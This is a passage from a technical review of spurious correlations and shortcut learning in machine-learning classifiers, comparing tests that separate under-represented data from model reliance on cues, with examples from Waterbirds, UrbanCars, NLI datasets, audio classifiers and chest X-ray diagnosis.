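| Attribute unseen in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

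The first two rows fit the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, because the features were already adequate and only the last layer needed correcting. When an attribute was rare, only better features helped, and not by much. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues classify as having attribute imbalance, ERM scored 68.6% and the best of the other algorithms scored 68.7%. Balancing can do little about attribute values that are missing altogether, since there are no examples to keep or reweight, though a few algorithms gained up to five points on one such dataset.

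The attribute-imbalance result is weaker than it looks. That row includes MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. With group labels, Idrissi and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.6% to 78.0% using group DRO, and Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost nine points by refitting the last layer. The row therefore partly reflects the lack of group labels. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty as well as in their dominant shift, so the comparison between rows is not controlled.

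Even where balancing worked, it had a drawback that worst-group accuracy does not measure. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision: a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong. For a model that flags disease, this means more false alarms.

### Removing one shortcut of several

Balancing groups removes the correlation only for attributes that someone has labelled. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens to unlabelled attributes. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. An alley or a fire hydrant matches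 a sedan, for example, and a cow matches a truck.

The table shows how far accuracy fell when the background, the object, or both were unusual for the car, compared with average accuracy on data like the training set. The balanced methods had labels for the background but not for the object.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
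| Subsampling by background | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO by background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last layer refitted by background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

Subsampling removed the reliance on the background but more than tripled the accuracy drop for unusual objects. Balancing by object had the reverse effect, raising the drop for unusual backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Worst-group accuracy would have hidden this trade-off, because accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose from about 29% to 57%, while accuracy on images where only the object was unusual fell from about 87% to 56%.

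The image counts suggest two reasons. Of 10,000 training images, 500 show an object that is unusual for the car. Balancing the backgrounds by subsampling keeps 1,000 images, about 50 of which show such an object. The network therefore has a tenth as many counterexamples to learn from. The object also predicts the label as well as before, while the background no longer does. Group DRO discards no images and still more than doubled the drop, so the loss of counterexamples cannot be the whole explanation. Refitting the last layer increased the drop only slightly, perhaps because the frozen features limit how much the network can come to rely on the other cue.

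Methods that use a briefly trained model to guess which examples are in the minority have a related problem, because networks learn the background and object shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, the ERM network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Li and colleagues ran *Just Train Twice*, reliance on the object grew if the first model was trained for one pass, and reliance on the background grew if it was trained for two.

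An engineer with labels for both cues can balance all eight groups. Doing this by subsampling brought every drop below 7 points, but it kept only 1% of the images, and average accuracy on data like the training set fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Each further attribute with two values at least doubles the number of groups, so the approach soon runs out of data. Balancing also requires knowing the cues, and nobody has a complete list of them for natural images. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%.

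### What a successful repair implies about the cause

Changing the data fixed the failure on Waterbirds, but this does not prove that the data alone caused it. In 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group error also depended on model size. They trained models of many sizes, with reweighted groups, on 3,000 examples, 90% of them from majority groups, in which the spurious features were much less noisy than the core ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%.

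Making the groups equal in size removed the large models' disadvantage. Making the spurious features noisy enough also removed it, even with the majority groups still at 90% of the data. The failure therefore required both unequal groups and spurious features with little enough noise. An engineer who tried only one of these changes would wrongly blame the proportions alone or the features alone.

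Balancing the data cannot separate the effect of biased data from the effect of a model's preference, because it removes the correlation that the preference acts on. In the linear classifier described earlier, even a very large spurious feature gains no early lead once the groups are equal. A model strongly inclined towards backgrounds and a model without that inclination would therefore both learn to use the bird. If the background matched the bird 95% of the time, only the first model would rely on the background early in training.

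The success of subsampling shows that the network's preference could not have caused the failure without the unbalanced proportions. But the preference may still have been necessary, and balancing the data does not remove it. The same kind of network can come to rely on another cue that predicts the label, as it did in UrbanCars. Margin control also supports this reading, since it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without changing the images or their proportions.

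Once the data is balanced, the spurious correlation can no longer explain the errors that remain. On Waterbirds, some of these errors probably come from mislabelled birds in the dataset. Others may occur because a background such as a forest can make a bird harder to see, even when it carries no information about the bird's class. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset in which bird and background were unrelated. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on images with ordinary backgrounds and 94.7% on images with plain grey ones.

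## Tests that tell the two causes apart

Balancing the data requires retraining the model, and even if this fixes the failure, it doesn't show what caused it. Other tests examine one step at a time between the data and the failure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates the two main steps, the spurious correlation in the data and the model's use of it. Checking a dataset can therefore reveal only the risk of a shortcut. Finding the shortcut itself requires checking the trained model, and even that usually doesn't show why training produced it.

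### Checks on the data alone

The easiest check is to count the examples in each group. If scarcity caused a failure, the failing groups should be small, and if a shortcut caused it, they should also be the groups in which the attribute points to the wrong label. Small size alone is weak evidence, because small groups don't always have higher loss. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. The model's loss was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though white patients made up 70.8%.

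Counts also do not show where a correlation came from. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a random sample of photographs would link the two. But if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the sampling created that correlation. As Steinmann and colleagues note, either correlation can become a shortcut, but better sampling would remove only the one with the signature.

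Mutual information, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues used to grade datasets, condenses the counts into one number. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, object that it measures only how often label and attribute occur together. Whether a model uses the attribute also depends on how easily it can learn each. A model that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour, however strong the correlation. In one of their own datasets, animals and plants come from Europe and Asia, and a linear classifier on pretrained features predicted the continent no better than chance.

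Their alternative, K, compares two versions of the same network on the worst test group. One version learned from reweighted groups ($M_{RW}$) and the other by ordinary training ($M_{ERM}$):

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{inputs},\,M_{RW})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{inputs},\,M_{ERM})}$$

On Waterbirds, adding noise to the birds raised K and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it, even though neither change affects the group counts. A drawback is that computing K requires training two models and labelling every group.

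An audit can cover part of this gap without training a model on the task itself. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) scored each recorded attribute on its utility (how much it reveals about the label) and its detectability (how well a model can infer it from the input). They applied the audit to the 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in ISIC 2019, using "malignant" or "benign" as the label.

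| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Only the year and the image size score high on both detectability and utility. Image height has nothing to do with whether a lesion is malignant, but it can indicate the camera or clinic. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but is unrelated to the label here, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial attribute and varied its utility. At the utilities they had measured in ISIC, the worst-case loss for a model that exploits the attribute was about 0.2 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. This figure does not predict whether a model will exploit the attribute.

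Detectability can be measured across all cases or only among cases with the same label. If a disease affects the image and is correlated with the attribute, the attribute may be detectable only because the disease is visible. Comparing only cases with the same label removes this effect. But if the input and the attribute both influence the label, this comparison can create a correlation between them that doesn't otherwise exist. For example, suppose two coins are flipped independently and the label records whether they match. Among the cases labelled "match", the result of one coin determines the other.

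Another audit is to train a model on only part of the input. In natural language inference, the task of MultiNLI, researchers found in 2018 that classifiers given only the second sentence (the hypothesis) beat chance on several datasets. This proves that the hypotheses contain cues to the label, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that the partial-input model had labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and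 the data.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, show the same gap between correlation and reliance under controlled conditions. Their examples have two yes-or-no properties, A and B, and A influences B. The network has to predict A, so B is a potential shortcut. In a small share of "unlinked" examples, they set B independently of A. When A and B were the horizontal and vertical position of a point, and the clusters of points did not overlap, a network trained in the ordinary way did not rely on the shortcut until about 99% of the examples followed the correlation. When linked and unlinked examples were put in separate batches, the network learned the true boundary even if only 1% of the examples were unlinked.

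The result changed when they made the boundary for A more complicated than the one for B. Networks of a fixed size then relied more on B as the boundary for A became more difficult, and larger networks relied on it less. When they made the clusters overlap, so that position could no longer determine A with certainty, larger networks were more likely to rely on B if unlinked examples were scarce. Neither auditing the correlation between A and B nor inspecting the networks' internal features could have predicted any of these differences. Networks that relied on B always had a strong dependence between the features learned for A and for B, but on the simpler tasks this dependence also appeared in networks that did not rely on B.

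### Changing one feature

The most direct test of reliance is to change one feature and record what happens to the output. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) connects the size of this change to the errors a model makes in use. Let h(z) be the output and let $\bar h(z_{core})$ be its average over the spurious feature's values, with the core features held fixed. Then

$$E\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{E\big[(\bar h(z_{core})-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error without reliance}}+\underbrace{E\big[(h(z)-\bar h(z_{core}))^2\big]}_{\text{added by reliance}}$$

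if the spurious feature adds no information about y in use once the core features are known. For example, suppose a model's output for "waterbird" is 0.9 when a bird is on water and 0.5 when the same bird is on land, and both backgrounds are equally common. The average is 0.7, each output is 0.2 away from it, and reliance adds 0.04 to the squared error.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran the test exactly on synthetic images called Squares. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and the label depends on whether the square is dark or bright. Background brightness matched the label in 98% of the training images. They then generated new images covering every combination of square and background brightness and recorded a ResNet-18's output for each. The model's output depended almost entirely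 on the background.

One test is to replace the forest behind a misclassified waterbird with a lake. If the model made the error only because it saw too few waterbirds on land in training, it should still misclassify the bird. If it uses the background, its answer should change. But a changed answer does not show whether biased data or the model's own preference caused the reliance, because both can produce it. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with an ideal classifier, as in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues.

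Edits can also mislead. Turning a daytime photograph into a night scene changes how the bird itself looks, so the output may change even if the model uses no shortcut. A crude edit may also change the output by producing an image unlike anything in the training data. Conversely, a model may rely on the background even when its answer stays the same, because the bird can be so clear that changing the background shifts the score without moving it past the threshold. Recording the score as well as the answer can reveal this. Some attributes, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, are very hard to edit. ShorT, a test for medical models, instead varies how strongly the model encodes the attribute.

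### Comparing natural examples

Without editing examples, researchers can compare those that contain the cue with those that lack it, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, provide the data for a useful control. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter, and trained matching classifiers on recordings without the second sound. They tested every classifier on both kinds of recording and scored each test by averaging recall on the target sound and recall on all other sounds.

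The table shows how much the score changed when the second sound was absent from the test recordings. The last column is that change minus the change for the classifier that could not have learned the cue.

| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | −0.075 | +0.098 | −0.173 |
| Dog, clock | +0.006 | +0.035 | −0.029 |
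| Bird, wind | −0.176 | −0.083 | −0.093 |
| Car, male speech | −0.130 | −0.006 | −0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | −0.268 | 0.000 | −0.268 |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the changes in the first column that the classifiers learned every shortcut except the clock. The second column suggests that those changes overstate the reliance on wind for birds and understate the reliance on laughter for applause. Bird recordings without wind were harder even for the classifier that had never been trained on windy ones, which accounts for nearly half of the drop. Applause without laughter was easier, which hid part of the reliance on laughter. Most of the individual scores have a margin of error of about 0.06, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

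### Why an accuracy gap does not prove reliance

Comparisons between groups are more common than either of these tests, because they need only the model's answers and a recorded attribute. The conditional mutual information

$$I(\hat Y;A\mid Y)=\sum_{\hat y,a,y}p(\hat y,a,y)\log\frac{p(\hat y,a\mid y)}{p(\hat y\mid y)\,p(a\mid y)}$$

measures whether the answer Ŷ still varies with the attribute among cases that have the same correct label. It is zero exactly when the model's error rates for each label are the same at every attribute value. For two labels, this is the fairness criterion called equalised odds.

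The value can be positive even when the model does not use the attribute. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives an example in which the model receives a single noisy measurement and no information about group membership. The true values average 1 in one group and 4 in another that is twice as large, so the overall average is 3. Because the measurement is noisy, the line that best fits the data is too flat, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. The smaller group's average is two units from the overall average and the larger group's is one unit away, so the average prediction for the smaller group is off by twice as much.

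Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern in NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. After ordinary training, accuracy across its groups had a standard deviation of 11.1 points, close to the 12.7 on Waterbirds. But K was 1.32 on Waterbirds and −0.47 on NICO++, so reweighting the groups made the worst NICO++ group slightly harder for the network. Something other than the measured correlation probably caused most of the NICO++ gap.

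K was also slightly negative on MultiNLI, but it is less reliable there. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO raised MultiNLI's worst-group accuracy by about ten points. K can also be low because the network has memorised the reweighted minority while still relying on the shortcut.

A value of zero for I(Ŷ;A|Y) doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the minority images may happen to be clearer than the rest, which can offset the errors the shortcut causes. Small test groups also make accuracy hard to measure. In most of their datasets, Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each minority group, so the measured accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the Squares images with two minority groups, the network's training accuracy was 100% in every group, but its accuracy on new images from the worst group was 1.8%.

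### Learning curves and the parts of an error

If scarcity causes a group's errors, they should fall as examples from that group are added. Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into three parts to work out when this should happen. They consider many models of the same kind, each trained on a different random dataset of the same size, and take the models' majority vote for each input. They then compare that vote with the answer of an optimal classifier, the best possible one given the recorded inputs.

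- Noise is the optimal classifier's own error.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the disagreement between the majority vote and the optimal answer.
- Variance is the disagreement between individual models and their majority vote.

For a group a, the expected error is the sum of the three, and the gap between two groups is

$$\bar\Gamma=\big|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\big|$$

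With squared error, bias and variance add. When error is measured by counting wrong answers, variance is subtracted on examples where the models' majority vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong vote may be right.

Each part needs a different repair. More examples of the same kind reduce variance. A more suitable model or training method reduces bias. Noise falls only if someone records new information about each case. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their errors without extra information or added bias or variance.

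Shortcuts fit into this scheme, though the paper does not discuss them. If some birds are so blurred that the background is the best available evidence, an optimal classifier will misclassify the blurred birds that appear on the wrong background, and those errors count as noise. If models trained on many datasets consistently follow the background even when the bird is clear, the resulting errors count as bias. If a model trained on one sample misjudges a rare species but a model trained on another recognises it, the errors count as variance. More data in the same proportions reliably reduces only variance, although bias may also shrink if the models needed more examples to learn the birds.

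The parts are hard to measure separately. Repeated training on random subsets gives an estimate of variance, but, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, researchers usually cannot estimate noise or bias directly because they do not have the optimal classifier. Comparing two models on the same data is easier, since the noise is the same for both and cancels out. Chen and colleagues also fit a learning curve to each group's error,

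$$\text{error}_a(n_a)=\alpha_a\,n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks with more data, and the second, $\delta_a$, is what would remain with unlimited data from the same source.

One test used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Growing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, and the fitted curves put it at about 4 points with unlimited data. More of the same data would barely change the gap in false positives (11.1% for men, 3.3% for women), which would stay at about 8 points. One estimate of the noise was also higher for men (10–19%) than for women (4–7%).

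Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men and that finer job categories might help, so more data would not be the obvious remedy. More data looked more useful for predicting book ratings from review text. The squared error there was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and they estimate that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the gap.

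In such curves, the shrinking term usually dominates at realistic dataset sizes, which makes the remainder hard to estimate. The way the dataset grows also matters. Adding examples to every group in proportion tests the effect of quantity, but adding only minority examples also raises their share, which weakens any spurious correlation. If the gap then narrows, either explanation could be right. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this problem in their duplication experiments by changing the share without adding new examples.

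### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

All of these tests require researchers to name an attribute first. Several methods also search for the attribute. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), for instance, looks for features shared by examples that belong to different classes but that the model puts in the same class. Researchers can measure how often such methods succeed, and how often they raise false alarms, only in cases where they already know which attributes, if any, the model relies on.

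Delzer and Bender provide such a measurement for SpRAy, a method from 2019. SpRAy computes a heatmap for each image showing which parts contributed to the model's answer, then groups similar heatmaps. Images classified by a watermark, for example, should fall into a different group from images classified by the face. They used nine versions of five image datasets, most with only 1,000 training and validation images. The counts below follow from the group sizes and label accuracies they report. A hit is a minority image that SpRAy placed in a minority group, and a false alarm is a majority image that it placed in a minority group.

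| Dataset and cue | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, two minority groups | 19 of 20 | 2 of 980 |
| Squares, background brightness, one minority group | 9 of 10 | 0 of 490 |
| Smiling faces, strength of a watermark | 13 of 20 | 29 of 980 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, hospital's colour tint | 9 of 10 | 2 of 490 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 162 of 239 | 75 of 1,061 |

Minority images are so rare among the smiling faces that, even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, more than two thirds of the images SpRAy flagged there were false alarms. The Camelyon17 row covers only the class that had a minority group. In the other class, where the two tints were equally common, about a third of SpRAy's labels were wrong.

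The other four versions did not yield complete labels good enough to use. Two of them were the versions of a hair-colour task in which the cue was the person's sex, where SpRAy often sorted the pictures by background colour instead. In one Camelyon17 version, it picked out images with a black bar. Both patterns may have been real correlations in the small samples, so scoring them as failures is somewhat harsh. However, the successes depended on Delzer and Bender drawing most of the clusters by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for, as automatic clustering almost never worked.

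Text allows a more direct approach, because a program can check whether a sentence contains a pattern. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a large language model read unlabelled training examples and propose patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then looked at examples that contained the pattern but had a different correct label, since a model that relies on the pattern should still favour the associated label there. Finally, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

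On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design. Treating every correlation as a shortcut would have produced one false alarm in ten for BERT and four in ten for RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but the test did not confirm that either model relied on it. For film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 word patterns it could check. It may have missed a reliance on sentiment words in general rather than on any particular one, because the rewritten reviews had to keep their sentiment and so presumably still contained other words that expressed it.

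The hit rate is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of the cues BERT uses. CivilComments allows a partial check because its annotators recorded which of eight demographic groups each comment mentions. Without using those records, *UNMASK* found patterns for six of the eight groups and missed "male" and "female".

Faulty rewriting could also cause false alarms. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six changed it, even a model without shortcuts should change its answers for them, which could lower the average probability by up to six points, twice the three-point threshold for calling a pattern a shortcut. The near-zero results for film reviews suggest that the problem is not general, but it makes the weaker positive results less certain. When several patterns occurred together, Ravuru and Srivastava also removed them all at once,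 so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

For sound, Bolaños and colleagues silenced short segments of a recording to find those that mattered most to the classifier. Six audio-language models described these segments, and a text model condensed the descriptions into a few recurring concepts. A concept counted if at least three of the six models supported it. The method identified three of the four shortcuts that the researchers judged the classifiers had learned: laughter, male speech and speaking. It missed the fourth, wind, reporting only "continuous sound". Wind also shows the smallest drop of the four after the control for harder recordings. The method did not falsely report clocks as a shortcut, and it reported none of the planted cues for the five classifiers trained without them.

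These numbers are small, and the count of false alarms covers only the planted cues. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also reported "beep" and "explosion". Most of the applause recordings contained crowds and many contained music, so "beep" may reflect a real cue, while "explosion" was probably a misclassified burst of clapping. A person still has to decide which of the reported concepts are worth investigating.

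### One accuracy gap, three causes

Suppose a bird classifier trained on 1,000 photographs gets every new picture right in its two large groups but only 70% right in its two small ones. Three different situations could produce this gap. In a fourth situation, the data contain a harmless correlation.

- **Under-representation only.** Every bird is clearly visible, but those on the rarer background belong to species with few training pictures. The model misjudges 30% of them, and which ones it misjudges depends on the sample.
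- **Correlation without reliance.** Every bird is clearly visible, the background matches the label 90% of the time, and the model uses only the bird.
- **Reliance explained by predictivity.** The background matches 90% of the time and 30% of the birds are too blurred to identify. The model follows the background for exactly those birds.
- **Reliance beyond predictivity.** Only 10% of the birds are too blurred, but the model follows the background for them and for another 20%.

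The group counts are in the same order as before: label 1 with each background, then label 2 with each background.

| Test | Under-representation only | Correlation without reliance | Reliance explained by predictivity | Reliance beyond predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group counts | 450 / 50 / 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 / 50 / 450 | 450 / 50 / 50 / 450 | 450 / 50 / 50 / 450 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
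| Accuracy from background alone | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy, large / small groups | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 70% |
| I(Ŷ;A\|Y), in bits | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Answers that change with the background | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| The same for an ideal classifier | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Source of errors in small groups | variance | no errors | noise | 10 points noise, 20 points bias |
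| Error in small groups with unlimited data in the same proportions | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% or more |

The group accuracies and the conditional mutual information are identical in three of the four columns, so neither can identify the cause. The data checks can identify pure under-representation, but they give the same result whether the model ignores the background, uses it sensibly or overuses it. Swapping backgrounds shows that the model relies on them in the last two columns, and only the comparison with an ideal classifier or a long learning curve can distinguish those two. A real model's errors may also have several causes, for instance if the birds on the rarer background are both unfamiliar and blurred.

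An engineer can estimate how many birds are too blurred to identify by covering the backgrounds and asking people to mark every bird they cannot classify. If they mark 10% of the pictures while the model's answer follows the background in 30%, the model is ignoring a usable bird in about 20%. Changing the training or adding more pictures of birds on the wrong background might correct those errors. For the remaining 10%, the engineer needs sharper photographs.

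## Separating the causes in medical imaging

Separating the effects of scarce data from those of a shortcut is harder in medicine than on Waterbirds, because a patient's age or sex is hard to edit out of an image and may be legitimate evidence about a disease. Most attempts use chest X-rays because hospitals have released large collections of them, including NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

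### Varying the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested under-representation directly in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases in the NIH collection, which has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and set the share of women in the training data at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They kept the total number of images the same and gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease, so the data had an attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation between sex and disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and checked it with two other architectures and on CheXpert.

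Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not detectably reduce performance on women. Larrazabal and colleagues report significance tests for these comparisons, which show that the drop recurred across splits but not how many patients it would affect.

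They attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images. Later experiments suggest that such differences often matter little. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fixed the number of images for fine-tuning and varied one group's share in eleven steps. A network that detected fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning images included older patients. But a network for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

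The proposed explanation is that a group's share matters only if the network's features separate the groups. Let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' features among patients with the same diagnosis, which is the largest difference in probability that the groups give to any set of feature values. Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups, and someone refits only the last layer on two datasets that differ only in group shares. The accuracies of the two resulting models on group a then satisfy

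$$|Acc'_a-Acc''_a|\;\le\;2\varepsilon+|Acc'-Acc''|$$

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the shares cannot move any group's accuracy by more than 4 points. In two large networks pretrained on X-rays, the features separated most by view and imaging procedure. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

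This does not refute the 2020 result. Larrazabal and colleagues trained whole networks, whereas Alloula and colleagues mostly refitted the last layer of networks that had already learned from both groups. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, a group's share of the training data affected its loss up to ten times as much.

### A sex gap from chest drains

Some performance gaps between men and women persist regardless of the share of women in the training set. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks on sets with 0, 50 or 100% women, using one image per patient because a few patients had more than a hundred. If imbalance were the only cause, the networks should always perform better on the sex with more training images. But for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest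 wall, they performed better on men in the NIH dataset and on women in CheXpert, whatever the training mix.

Anatomy was one possible cause of the gap, because breast tissue can hide part of the lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this hampers human radiologists too. But when Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cropping the bottom two fifths of every image, the gap remained. Anatomy also doesn't easily explain why the gap reversed between datasets. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever dataset the training images came from. This suggests that the cause is something in the test images or their labels.

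*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) identified chest drains as a likely cause. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays, and many of the positive images show patients already being treated. The networks predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was visible, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition.

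The frequency of drains differed between men and women. In CheXpert, drains appeared in about half of the pneumothorax images of each sex, but also in 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax and 14.7% of the women without it. A rule based only on the presence of a drain would therefore have an AUC of 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men. In NIH, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which makes the men's cases easier to detect. Drains could explain both the gap between the sexes and its reversal between the datasets.

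AUC differed significantly between the sexes on a CheXpert test set with the natural distribution of drains. After Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of images with drains, the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence, but they had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert images, and a real difference can lose significance in a small sample. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they also found a second possible spurious cue, heart monitor cables. Among images without the condition, these cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the cluster that the network handled worst and in 10% of a sample from the cluster it handled best.

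Counting patients by sex and disease would not have revealed the problem with drains, and adding women would not have solved it. Drains also complicate the experiments on sex ratios. In CheXpert, a drain is 3.4 times as common in women with pneumothorax as in women without it, while the ratio for men is only 2.2. Changing the sex ratio of a training set therefore changes how well a drain predicts the label, even if both sexes have the same number of cases. Because drains do predict the label, these results do not show whether the networks rely on them more than an ideal classifier would.

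### Shortcut testing

Researchers can balance a test set by drains, but age and race have no single visible sign that they could balance or remove. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, change the network instead. Their method, ShorT, works as follows when the attribute is age:

1. Train a network to detect the disease, freeze it, and fit a linear predictor of age to its last layer of features. The average error in years measures how strongly the network encodes age, with a smaller error meaning stronger encoding.
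2. Train new networks with a second output that predicts age. Multiply the gradient that this output sends back to the shared layers by a constant.
3. Repeat with 25 values of the constant and five random starts for each, which gives 125 networks.
4. Measure each network's encoding and unfairness, and test whether the two are correlated.

If θ stands for the parameters of the shared layers and λ for the constant, step 2 amounts to the update

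$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{disease}+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{age}\right)$$

A positive λ makes the shared layers encode more about age. A negative λ reverses the gradient, so these layers learn features that make age harder to predict. At zero, the network learns only to predict the disease.

To measure unfairness by age, Brown and colleagues fit a curve of the network's positive answers against age, separately for patients with and without the disease, and average the sizes of the two slopes. They call this average separation. A value of 0.01 means that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, the odds of a positive answer change by about 10% per decade of age.

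The main task was to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in NIH images. The features of an ordinary network trained on this task predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network had therefore learned some information about age, though nobody had trained it to.

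Brown and colleagues then made two more versions of the training data, one biased and one balanced, by dropping some patients. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. In the biased version they were 11.2 years older, and in the balanced version the ages roughly matched. The table gives the correlation between encoding and unfairness, with signs set so that a positive number means stronger encoding went with more unfairness.

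| Disease and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | biased | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion rows work as a controlled experiment on the data, because the same architecture and procedure produced a strong shortcut when age was correlated with the disease and no detectable one when it was not. Balancing the ages did not lower average AUC (0.883, against 0.882 on the original data). On the original data, making networks encode less about age made them slightly fairer but less accurate. For enlarged hearts, some networks that encoded less about race were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

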